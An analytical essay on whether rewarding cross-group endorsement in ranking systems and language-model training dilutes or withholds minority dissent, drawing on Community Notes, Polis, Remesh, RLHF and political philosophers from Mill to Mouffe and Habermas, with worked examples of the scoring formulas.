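# Does training on cross-group endorsement erase minority dissent from model outputs?

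## Cross-group endorsement and how it enters training

Cross-group endorsement is approval of the same item by members of groups that usually disagree. Some online platforms use it to decide which of their users' texts to display. AI researchers have begun to use it, or similar measures, to decide what a language model should write. Supporters value it as a corrective to systems that reward outrage. The concern is that a text everybody accepts may leave out the objection of the minority, meaning the smaller side on the question at hand.

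*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) contains a mild example. The researchers asked people in the UK whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and had a language model draft a joint statement from three of the replies. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another was mainly content. The third wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel, wears tyres into airborne particles and kills people, without shortening journeys much. According to the model's statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement should be stricter near schools and other places with many pedestrians, and drivers should learn more about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

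A model could instead have set out the case for lower limits in full. A reward for cross-group endorsement would probably favour the compromise, since people who are broadly content with the limits would mark down an argument for changing them. The compromise keeps something of the objector's view, but it treats fuel and pollution as topics for driver education and no longer as reasons for a lower limit. This is dilution, where a dissenting view appears in a weakened form or without its reasons. It differs from withholding, where a dissenting text exists and readers never see it.

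A statement could report that most of the group accept the present speed limits and that one member wants them lowered, and give that member's reasons. All three people might endorse it as a fair account. Cross-group endorsement therefore does not in itself force a minority's case out of a text. The outcome depends partly on whether raters approve of conclusions they share or of descriptions they recognise as accurate. The speed-limit example is a single case, though Bakker and colleagues picked it at random from statements on divisive questions. One paragraph in a text box also falls short of principled dissent, which is a position that a minority holds over time, for reasons it can state, after hearing the majority's case.

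### Bridging-based ranking

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies its title to any ranking algorithm that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. The paper criticises engagement-based ranking, in which a platform predicts which posts will make a user click, comment or linger, and puts those at the top. Divisive and sensational material attracts attention, and the ranking rewards it with more, which gives anyone who wants money, status or power a reason to produce more of it. Ovadya cared about this effect on producers at least as much as about what any reader sees, and argued that a purely chronological feed would not fix it, because it rewards whoever posts most.

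Ovadya gave the example of two articles about immigration, one likely to deepen the division between opposing sides and one likely to help them understand each other. An engagement ranking ignores that difference and will often favour the divisive article, while a bridging ranking promotes the other. Ovadya conceded that researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems cause division, and that heavy-handed bridging might hamper necessary activism.

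The idea predates its name. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, trace the first implementation to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. They describe the aim as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides while leaving room for productive conflict. Understanding can't be observed directly, so most systems instead measure approval by clusters of people who would normally disagree.

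That substitution matters for dissent because an item can win approval on both sides either by helping each understand the other or by committing neither to anything. ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction for peacebuilders, gives the example of a negotiation whose parties cannot agree how to distribute benefits and burdens, so they agree that the distribution should be "fair". Both sides accept the wording but still disagree about how to distribute the benefits and burdens.

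### Community Notes, Polis and Remesh

The social network X launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. The algorithm infers those points of view from past ratings, placing people far apart if they keep rating the same notes in opposite ways. It then attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoint (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). The remaining support is the note intercept, the score that determines whether the note appears. Rating a note helpful is not quite the same as agreeing with it, since a person can find a note helpful even when it counts against their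 own side.

Other platforms have followed. Meta initially based its version on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, reports a YouTube pilot in 2024 and a TikTok feature called Footnotes in 2025.

Polis is an open-source tool for large public consultations, which Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how the software places people with similar voting records near one another, sorts them into groups, and identifies the statements likely to win approval in every group. The standard Polis report also shows the groups and how far each one agrees with each statement. Readers can therefore see what a dissenting group thinks, unless someone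 takes only the list of shared statements from the report.

Remesh is a commercial platform on which a moderator puts open questions to a group, often live. Participants answer in their own words, then vote on whether they agree with other people's answers and choose between pairs of them. With hundreds of participants, nobody can vote on everything, so a statistical model fills in the missing votes. Revel and Pénigaud put its accuracy at 75 to 80 per cent. Remesh then calculates agreement separately for groups such as age bands, religions or nationalities, using details that participants gave at the start. The United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues, including in Libya and Yemen. Konya and colleagues describe a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which the organisers ranked answers partly by their approval in whichever group liked them least.

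On Remesh, the organisers fix the groups in advance, while Polis and Community Notes derive them from the votes. Either way, the systems protect groups, and minorities only incidentally. If a tenth of participants reject a popular statement but are spread evenly across every age band, religion and voting cluster, each group still approves it by a wide margin, and the statement counts as common ground.

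### How human ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At this stage, the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the writing they want. This adjusts the model's internal numerical settings to make that kind of writing more probable.

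People generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings. People rate or compare a sample of answers, and the reward model learns from those judgments to score any number of answers that no person has read. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Over many rounds, this shifts the language model's ordinary output. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the reward model imitates human evaluation and takes its place during training.

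The effect of training then depends on whose ratings are used and what the raters were judging. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used three reward models at once: one trained on real users' "love" reactions, one on expert annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and one on examples of harmful text. A model trained on users' "love" reactions will write somewhat differently from one trained on experts' choices.

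RLHF usually pools raters' preferences as though they came from one person, an assumption that Bakker and colleagues set out to drop. If seven raters in ten prefer one answer to a divisive question, a pooled reward model learns to score that answer higher, and the other three raters have little effect. Cross-group endorsement seems better for minorities by comparison, because strong opposition from even one small group lowers an item's score. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-group score partly for this reason, to guard against the tyranny of the majority. But the same rule also lets the majority block text that the small group wants.

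### Three routes into a model

Cross-group endorsement can be used to select among finished drafts. Bakker and colleagues had their model produce 16 candidate statements for each set of opinions. A reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each candidate, based on the question and the participant's written opinion. A social welfare function then combined these predictions into one group score per candidate, and the highest-scoring candidate won. In the speed-limit case the function was a plain average, so it measured approval within a mixed group and did not require every camp's consent. A draft that puts the minority's case may well be among the 15 rejected candidates, in which case the model wrote the dissent and the selection step withheld it.

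The same team tried to preserve that range of stances by fine-tuning the model on candidates that participants had rated highly for quality, ignoring the agreement ratings at that step. This did not fully separate fine-tuning from approval, because the candidates shown to participants in the second round of training had already ranked highest for predicted approval. Some of that selection could therefore still affect what the model learned to write.

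Cross-group endorsement can also enter training earlier, through the choice of written rules. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of such rules, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to ask 1,002 Americans what the rules should be. The researchers ranked 275 statements by cross-group approval, kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, and reworded these as 75 instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". Two opposed statements were left out for lack of consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

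On this route, people endorse rules without ever seeing the answers, and those rules can either preserve or reduce dissent. One rule that passed favoured information that reflects all sides of a situation. Taken at face value, it would require a model to include minority views. Another favoured the response that least promotes extreme beliefs, and a model could follow it by leaving out some minority views. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model follows any particular rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the rules govern the model even when the person using it had disagreed with them.

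In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) followed the drafting half of this route with Remesh, producing guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The guidelines had 75 to 81 per cent public support, but the team did not train a model on them.

The most direct method is to use predicted cross-group approval as the reward. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed this in 2025 as reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note, the system would compute the note's likely score from those predictions, and training would push the language model towards notes that score well. Li and colleagues warned that a naive version would settle on a bland, inoffensive style. The pool of rejected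 drafts matters less with this method, because training makes the model less likely to write such drafts at all.

### Ranking a text and training a writer

Much of the evidence from real use concerns ranking, especially on Community Notes, whose notes and ratings X publishes. Ranking acts on texts that people have already written. When X does not show a note, researchers can still read it, and its author can make the same argument elsewhere. Training changes the model that writes the text, so it also affects answers to questions that no rater considered, and it may leave no unshown text to count.

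Evidence about ranking bears on training because it shows which texts win approval across groups, and a reward model would learn from approvals of this kind. It is much less clear how much training would change a language model's outputs. Human contributors have motives besides a high score, which Li and colleagues regard as some safeguard against uniformity. A model in training has no such motives and can try far more variations, so its wording may end up blander than anything people submitted. The effect could also be smaller than the ranking evidence suggests, because developers can combine the approval score with other rewards, such as the novelty reward that Li and colleagues suggest. If Community Notes turns out to withhold a certain kind of note, there is reason to suspect that a model rewarded with note scores would stop writing such notes. Confirming this would require training a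 model and comparing its outputs before and after.

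## What critics of consensus say dissent is for

If training on cross-group endorsement stopped a model from writing a minority's case, the harm would depend on how valuable that case was, and to whom. Political philosophers have long argued about this, mostly in the context of laws, elections and public debate. Some of their arguments also apply to a formula that scores texts, but others depend on features of politics that social network notes and chatbot answers lack.

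### Mill on opinions that go unheard

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than those who hold it. He gave four reasons. The opinion may be true, and anyone who refuses to hear it because they are sure it is false assumes that they cannot be wrong. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks, which Mill considered the most common case. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, with little idea of the grounds for it. In time they may also forget what it means and merely repeat the words.

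Mill used Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated Europeans admired it, as an example of someone who held part of the truth. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth, but that Rousseau saw things they had overlooked, such as the worth of a simple life and the damage done by an artificial society. He did not much mind that Rousseau exaggerated, because he thought one-sided people tend to be the most energetic and the most likely to get others' attention. A joint statement by Rousseau and his opponents might have been more accurate than either side's writings but had far less effect.

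Cross-group endorsement helps with one of Mill's worries. He observed that people who distrust their own judgment still trust "the world", by which each means their own party, sect, church or social class. Requiring a text to win approval from outside its author's camp offers some protection against that habit. But when both camps share an assumption, a text that challenges it has to win approval from both. Mill also expected people to stop understanding assumptions that nobody contests.

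Mill was writing against legal bans and social penalties severe enough to cost people their living, so a low score is not censorship in his sense. X's penalty is much milder. Contributors lose the ability to write new notes if raters judge too many of their earlier ones unhelpful, but they can earn it back. Anyone who suspects that an unshown note was right can still look it up in the public data, which partly addresses Mill's point that a rejected opinion may be true. The public data does not help readers who never encounter a challenge to what they already believe. How much those readers lose depends on what else they read. One missing note matters little if the post already has hundreds of hostile replies, but someone who gets most of their political information from a single model loses more when it leaves out an argument.

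Mill also thought people should hear the dissenting case from those who believe it and will do their utmost for it, not only from their own teachers, who present it with a refutation attached. A model trained to win general approval is poorly suited to that role. Where a doctrine had no opponents left, Mill wanted teachers to contrive a substitute, and he cited the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argues against a candidate for sainthood. A user could ask a model to play that part. But Mill thought it absurd to turn away real opponents who were offering the same service.

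### Rescher and Mouffe against agreement as a goal

Mill expected people to agree about more and more as knowledge advanced, and on the whole he welcomed it. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Pluralism Against the Demand for Consensus*, questioned whether a society needs agreement to work. *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism* (2015) reports that he considered it dangerous and misleading to base social harmony on consensus. His alternative was acquiescence. People can go along with an arrangement that none of them thinks best, because they all recognise the available alternatives are worse. Flatmates may keep to a cleaning rota on these terms for years while disagreeing about what a fair rota would be.

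People can acquiesce in something they would not endorse. A Community Notes rater who thinks a note unhelpful might still accept that other readers should see it, but X asks raters whether the note is helpful. A platform could instead ask whether raters can accept a note being shown, and more dissenting notes would probably pass. Rescher's argument also applies more strongly to some systems than to others. X must either show a note to everyone or not, so its users need a common arrangement, even if they only tolerate it. A chatbot can give different people different answers, so its users have less need to settle on one.

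Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, made a more radical objection to theorists' hope that free and equal citizens, reasoning together under fair rules, could reach political agreements that all of them had good reason to accept. She argued that people hold conflicting values and that no amount of reasoning will resolve the conflict. In her view, a discussion ends in a decision because somebody closes it, and closing it shuts out other possibilities, so every consensus excludes someone.

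Mouffe accepted decisions and compromise, though she regarded compromise as a temporary pause in a continuing confrontation. She objected that theorists presented the outcome as what reason or morality requires, which hid the fact that other positions had been excluded. She also warned that if politics offers no real clash of positions, some people lose interest in it, and others put their passions into ethnic, religious or moral causes that democratic institutions cannot manage. She wanted opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but don't question each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, which she called a "conflictual consensus".

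Much of this does not apply to a note or a model's answer, because a reader who disagrees can ignore it. Mouffe's argument is stronger where a cross-group score feeds into a decision that people must live with, as when Taiwan consulted the public through Polis about regulating Uber. It also has some force against the rules that Huang and colleagues selected by cross-group approval, since these govern how a model behaves towards people who voted against them. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes a similar complaint about mini-publics, the small panels of citizens that governments convene to discuss a policy. Schritt's fieldwork suggests that these panels help to produce consensual recommendations that can then pass for the voice of the people. Critics have said comparable things about the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts joint statements for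 divided groups.

Her point about disguise does apply to texts that bind nobody. Staff at a platform decide how high a note must score, and the organisers of a Remesh dialogue decide which groups to count. Different choices would let different texts through. A platform that presents the winning text as neutral hides those choices from its readers. But Mouffe's argument that every consensus excludes someone cannot show that cross-group endorsement is worse than the alternatives, because editors, majority votes and chronological feeds exclude things too. How much each one excludes is an empirical question.

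In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) raised a related objection to Ovadya's proposal. Clyde argued that a platform that optimises too hard for any single measure of bridging may reduce polarisation by softening or silencing opposing views, and asked whether climate campaigners ought to tone down alarming news. The article contains no data, but its prediction is about scoring rules, so researchers could test it by giving raters equally accurate warnings in milder and starker versions.

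### Whose speech counts as reasonable

Clyde's example concerns tone as well as content. Mill wrote that unpopular opinions can get a hearing only through "studied moderation of language", while people who defend the prevailing opinion can be abusive and win praise for their zeal.

The political scientist Lynn Sanders made a similar point in *Against Deliberation* (1997), in passages that Peter Levine quotes and discusses. Sanders argued that calls for rational, moderate and unselfish discussion implicitly exclude talk that is impassioned, extreme or the product of a particular interest. Citizens who are better at the approved style therefore appear to be better democrats. She did not think the others could solve this by improving their arguments, because listeners may ignore some people however good their reasons are, and good reasons do not remedy unstated prejudice.

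Scudder (2015) groups Sanders with the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Both held that rules which admit only rational argument favour those in power, including white men, and exclude groups that rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young called part of this problem internal exclusion, in which people have a place in the discussion but others do not take what they say seriously. Young and Sanders were thinking of social groups, such as women, who make up about half of most electorates, and these groups are not always the smaller side on a question.

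Levine takes these concerns seriously, and found with Rose Marie Nierras that many activists from the Global South felt them acutely. But he points out that powerful people often feel no need to give reasons. Autocrats can say "because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give them. A standard of reasoned argument can therefore help the weaker side as well as hurt it.

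Some of what Sanders described disappears when strangers rate short written texts, because nobody interrupts and the author isn't in the room. The preference for moderate prose remains, and training could strengthen it, because a reward model learns whatever features of a text tend to go with approval. A model might also help an angry objector reach the other side by restating the objection in terms they would be willing to read. But the anger is sometimes part of the message. If a woman says that a badly designed junction killed her brother, and the model writes that some residents have concerns about road safety, readers no longer know what happened or how much it matters to her.

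### The case for aiming at agreement

Mouffe and Rescher both wrote against Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher the DeepMind system is named after. His late writings welcome disagreement more than their criticism might suggest. People who argue for a claim present it as correct, and so as something that others ought to accept too. For Habermas, aiming at agreement in this sense made political disputes fiercer. "To argue is to contradict," he wrote in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). People correct their mistakes only if others are free, and even encouraged, to say no to them.

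Habermas (2020), in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, thought that public debate could not reach a general consensus and was better judged by the quality of the contributions. He wrote that debate should contribute a "well-informed and justified dissensus" to an election. The only consensus he presupposed was on constitutional principles, above all the principle that citizens obey only laws they have given themselves. Without that consensus, an outvoted minority would have no reason to accept the result. He also endorsed Lafont's objection to theorists who think that disagreement extends even to fundamental principles. If reasons never affected the outcome of elections, voters would surely notice, and it would be hard to explain why they keep arguing.

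On this account, Habermas and Mouffe agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Both expected lasting conflict between opponents who share some democratic principles and do not treat each other as enemies. They disagreed about whether reasons could ever settle a conflict over basic political principles. Habermas thought that questions of justice have better and worse answers. Mouffe thought that coming to accept an adversary's view is more like a religious conversion than rational persuasion.

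Habermas's position partly supports cross-group endorsement. He held that justifying a norm to people means convincing all of them that it serves everyone's interests equally. On this view, a minority's refusal to endorse a proposed rule is some evidence against it, which a simple majority vote would ignore. But he valued agreement that results from people examining each other's reasons. A reward model predicts approval without any such exchange, and a rater may approve of a text simply because it avoids the point in dispute. A carefully reasoned dissent could therefore score badly on cross-group approval even if it met Habermas's standard well.

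In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed meta-consensus, a kind of agreement that people can reach while still disagreeing about what to do. People can accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that the disputed beliefs are credible, and that certain options are the ones worth considering, and still choose differently. In the argument over speed limits, all three participants might accept that deaths, pollution and journey times matter, and that it is reasonable to differ over how much fuel a lower limit would save. They could agree that the options are to lower the limits, keep them or enforce them better, and one of them could still want the limits lowered while the others did not.

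A scoring rule could aim at this by asking raters whether a text fairly states a position that a reasonable person might hold. An opponent can say yes to that without conceding anything, and some training methods similarly reward answers that present several positions. The rule would still exclude some views, because somebody has to decide which values and options count as legitimate, and a view that both camps consider unacceptable would fail here too. Mouffe accepted that a democracy has to put some limits on public confrontation, but she asked that people acknowledge these limits as political choices.

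Advocates of bridging reply that they never wanted everyone to believe the same things. The aim that Konya and colleagues describe leaves room for productive conflict. Some advocates borrow from peacebuilding the idea of changing how people conduct a conflict without changing what it is about. Mill offers them some support. He admitted that free discussion often makes sectarians worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He expected calmer bystanders to benefit, and a feed that rewards hostility may well leave fewer of them.

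The reply is convincing about what the designers want, but critics can accept it and still doubt that approval from both sides is a good measure of that goal.

### Which dissent deserves a place

No position in this debate requires giving every unpopular claim equal prominence. X does not erase principled dissent when it declines to show a note that is plainly wrong. Before concluding that a system has erased principled dissent, an evaluator must distinguish such dissent from factual error, bad faith and mere unpopularity.

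Some errors are easy to identify. If a note gives a road's speed limit as 40 mph and the official order sets it at 30, the note is wrong. Whether a lower limit would lengthen journeys is also a factual question, but studies may conflict, and the answer may vary from road to road. Cross-group approval can't settle such questions, since both groups may share a mistake. People with the relevant records or expertise have to judge, and they should show their evidence so that others can dispute it. Mill argued that it is reasonable to presume an opinion is true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but not to assume it is true in order to stop people from trying to refute it.

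A dissenter can be both principled and wrong. People sometimes hold a false belief for decades, with reasons, after hearing all of the majority's arguments. A model can include such a view without endorsing it, by reporting the view and the reasons for it and then explaining why the evidence counts against it.

Bad faith is harder to establish. Mill listed the worst offences in argument as sophistry, suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side's opinion, but he observed that people constantly commit all of these in perfect good faith, so calling them dishonest is rarely justified. A single text gives little evidence of bad faith, so it helps to look at conduct over time, such as one person using several accounts to pose as different people. A platform's staff can see such patterns, but raters cannot. Raters from the opposing camp seem especially unsuited to judging motives. Mill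 thought that people with unpopular opinions were particularly likely to be called bad or immoral, because they are few and hardly anyone else cares to defend them.

A low score shows only that a view is unpopular, not why. An evaluator who treated low scores as evidence that dissent was illegitimate could never find erasure, because every missing view would seem to have been rightly excluded. The people who judge a view's accuracy and reasons therefore must not have seen the scores.

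No single judge is right for all of this. Dissenters are the best judges of whether a text states their case properly, since an opponent may honestly believe that a weak version is the real one. Finding out whether dissenters hold the view over time, and after hearing the other side, takes more than one conversation, and most rating systems don't collect that kind of evidence. Somebody still has to choose the experts and limit which views count, perhaps to those that respect the democratic principles that Habermas and Mouffe both took as common ground. An evaluator can at least publish the criteria and the cases on which the judges disagreed.

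### Withholding, dilution, conformity and conversion

A minority view can go missing at several points between the person who holds it and the person who reads the output.

Withholding happens when a system decides which notes to display. Suppose a contributor adds an accurate note to a post celebrating a new bypass, pointing out that the traffic forecast ignored a planned housing estate. Supporters of the bypass rate the note unhelpful, so it never appears. To detect withholding, researchers can have independent judges assess both shown and unshown notes, then check whether sound dissenting notes go unshown more often than equally sound notes that please everyone.

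A count of viewpoints can miss dilution because a weakened version of the objection still appears. For example, a midwife objects to closing a rural maternity ward because some women in labour would then be fifty minutes from the nearest hospital. The group's statement supports the closure and adds that transport deserves consideration. An evaluator who only checked for a mention of transport would record her view as present. It is better to ask the midwife whether the statement contains her objection and her reason for it.

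Conformity begins before there is a text to rank. Mill wrote that social intolerance does not root out opinions but leads people to disguise them. He added that some people avoid the need for disguise by keeping to small practical matters and staying away from principles. A Community Notes contributor who has seen several notes about the conduct of a war fail might likewise stop writing them and only correct the dates of photographs. Her notes would then succeed, but the published data would not show that she still held her opinion of the war. To find that out, researchers would have to ask her in private, or compare what people write when agreement is rewarded with what they write when it is not.

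Conversion means the dissenter's opinion has changed. A resident opposes a lower speed limit because he expects long delays. The council tries the limit on a neighbouring road, journeys take half a minute longer, and he changes his mind. His view has not been erased, because he was free to keep it, he heard the case against it, and he can say what persuaded him. Mill thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and gravity of the truths that people no longer dispute. He considered the loss of live opponents a drawback, though smaller than the gain, and a text can reduce that drawback by recording the old objection and the answer to it. Residents who still oppose the limit have as much claim to be heard as before.

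Another resident might switch because the draft statement made her think all her neighbours already agreed. A table of opinions before and after would not distinguish her from the first resident. Mouffe would doubt that reasons fully explain any change of political allegiance, and people often have mixed motives. An evaluator can still ask people who switched to state their old case fairly and explain what was wrong with it, then ask again some weeks later, when nobody is rewarding agreement. The first resident could point to the half minute, while the second would have trouble giving any reason except her neighbours' apparent agreement.

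## What the scoring formulas reward

Whether a bridging system withholds a minority's case depends first on how it scores texts. Community Notes, Polis and Remesh each turn votes into one number per text, using formulas short enough to work through by hand. The score depends only on who approved the text and how the system groups those people, not on the text's wording.

### The Community Notes model

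X was still Twitter, and Community Notes still Birdwatch, when Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model. It starts from a large and mostly empty table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

*rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)*

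The global mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient a given rater is. The two factors are the inferred viewpoints of the rater and the note, expressed as positions on a line. The product of the factors raises the predicted rating if the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept captures the part of the note's ratings that the other terms don't explain.

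In the 2022 version, a note's status depended only on its intercept. Twitter displayed notes with an intercept of 0.40 or above and classified those at −0.08 or below as not helpful. Notes in between needed more ratings and stayed hidden.

To find all these values at once, the algorithm minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty, known as regularisation, limits how much a handful of ratings can influence the result. It is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining a note's support by general helpfulness therefore carries five times the penalty weight of explaining it by viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes support to viewpoint wherever the ratings allow it. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately, knowing that the system would hide some good notes, because they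 thought that displaying a poor note would do more harm than missing a good one.

### Two notes, two camps

Leave the penalties aside for a moment. Suppose the global mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for everybody, and that raters fall into two camps, one with a factor of +0.5 and the other with −0.5. Everyone in the first camp gives a note 1, and everyone in the other gives it 0. The model has to satisfy two equations:

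*1 = 0.3 + note intercept + 0.5 × note factor*

*0 = 0.3 + note intercept − 0.5 × note factor*

Adding them gives a note intercept of 0.2, and the note factor is then 1. The note stays hidden. If both camps instead rate a note 0.8, its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.5, so it appears.

The size of the camps doesn't affect the intercept here. If the enthusiastic camp had ninety raters and the hostile one ten, the divisive note would have an average rating of 0.9, but its intercept would still be 0.2. With these numbers, a note that one camp rates 1 needs an average rating of at least 0.4 from the other camp, however small that camp is.

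The penalties matter most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose the first camp gives a note 1 and nobody from the other camp rates it. The model must account for the 0.7 above the baseline, but the ratings can't show how much of it comes from general helpfulness and how much from shared viewpoint. The fit therefore uses the mixture with the smallest total penalty. With plenty of ratings, that is an intercept of about 0.31 and a factor of about 0.78, so the note stays hidden. With equal penalties on intercepts and factors, the intercept would be 0.56 and the note would appear, so the uneven penalties are what keep the note hidden without ratings from the other camp.

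The real system first fits the model and gives the notes provisional labels. It then drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time and fits the model again without them. In the 2022 data, this filter and a similar one for people who wrote poorly rated notes removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. Someone who often disagreed with the eventual verdict therefore had no say in the final score. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists later additions, including a requirement that the note factor be between −0.5 and 0.5, which the divisive note in the example would also fail.

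Twitter had previously displayed any note that at least 84 per cent of its raters called helpful. In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by this rule with notes chosen by the new kind of model. People who saw the new model's notes were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw the old rule's notes were 22 per cent less likely. Democrats found the new model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. This is decent evidence that the formula works better than a headcount for people whom a headcount serves badly. Even so, in a later survey nearly 80 per cent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful. The surveys also used notes that had already scored fairly well, so they could not measure the value of those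 that scored badly.

### Multiplying and taking the minimum

Polis and Remesh use simpler scores. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas. Polis calculates group-aware consensus by multiplying a statement's approval rates across the opinion groups. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate among the groups.

In a hypothetical population, 70 per cent of people belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. They vote on three statements: a majority claim that the minority rejects, a minority dissent that the majority rejects, and a mild statement that most people in both groups find acceptable.

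| Statement | Approval in the 70% group | Approval in the 30% group | Average approval | Polis product | Remesh minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's claim | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minority's dissent | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mild statement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Average approval ranks the majority's claim first by a narrow margin. Both bridging scores rank the mild statement far ahead, with the claim and the dissent tied for last. Community Notes would produce the same ranking as the bridging scores. If these approval rates were average ratings from the two camps in the earlier example, the claim and the dissent would each get an intercept of 0.25, and the mild statement would just reach 0.40.

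*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether statements win approval across groups because each side can read its own meaning into them, as when negotiators agree that a distribution should be "fair". It used a language model to estimate how ambiguous each statement was in four Polis datasets, and found no significant association between ambiguity and cross-group approval. The minimum and product formulas also gave very similar results on that data. The ambiguity finding counts against the idea that bridging scores mainly select vague wording, at least among short statements written by ordinary participants. The winning statements may still be ones that avoid the minority's main complaint, since a statement can be specific about something else.

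The product and the minimum favour different distributions of support when groups differ in size. Blair and colleagues take the same 70/30 population and fix total approval at 60 people out of 100. Remesh, which uses the minimum, gives its highest score when 42 of those people come from the large group and 18 from the small one, so that each group approves at 60 per cent. The Polis score, which uses the product, is 0.36 for that split. It rises to 0.43 if 30 people come from each group, which is everyone in the small group but only three in seven of the large one. One extra supporter raises the approval rate more in a group of 30 than in a group of 70, and the product does not weight the groups by size. Polis therefore somewhat favours a small group, provided the software has recognised it as a group.

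This advantage can shrink when few people have voted. Blair and colleagues reproduced the Polis score, including its practice of adding two imaginary votes, one of them an agreement, to each group's tally so that a few early votes don't have too much influence. If only three members of the small group have voted on a statement and all three disagree, the formula gives an approval of 0.2 instead of zero.

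### A veto without a voice

In the table, the minority's rejection moves the majority's claim from first place to joint last, which is something like a veto. Average approval gives the minority no comparable power, since the claim scored 0.73 with nine-tenths of the minority against it. The rejection is not quite a real veto because Polis and Remesh rank statements against one another, so a statement that one group detests can still come first if every other statement scores lower.

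The same arithmetic disadvantages the dissent. The minority already approves of it unanimously, so the dissent's score can rise only if more of the majority approve of it too. To match the mild statement, it would need approval from 49 per cent of the majority under the Polis formula and 70 per cent under the Remesh one, and with that much majority support it would hardly be a dissent.

The dissent also came last on average approval, with 0.37, so the dissenters do not lose a hearing when bridging replaces averaging. The majority does lose its guaranteed hearing, which makes the two groups equal on paper. In practice the majority may mind less. If most people favour the present speed limit and neither side's statement gets through, the limit stays and the majority has what it wanted, while the dissenters needed someone to hear their case before anything could change.

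All the formulas above score each text separately, so they don't account for whether a group already likes one of the high-scoring texts. Voting theorists have studied how to choose a set of candidates that together represent the electorate. One condition, called justified representation, applies to any group that is large enough to deserve a place and has a candidate that all its members approve. If an organiser is choosing four statements for 100 people, a group of 25 is large enough. If all 25 approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve at least one of the four chosen.

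The 30 dissenters qualify, so at least one of the four statements the organiser picks must be approved by at least one of them. But 21 of the 30 also approve the mild statement, so choosing it satisfies the condition even if the dissent appears nowhere in the selection. The rule does not protect the position the dissenters feel most strongly about, because approval votes don't record strength of feeling.

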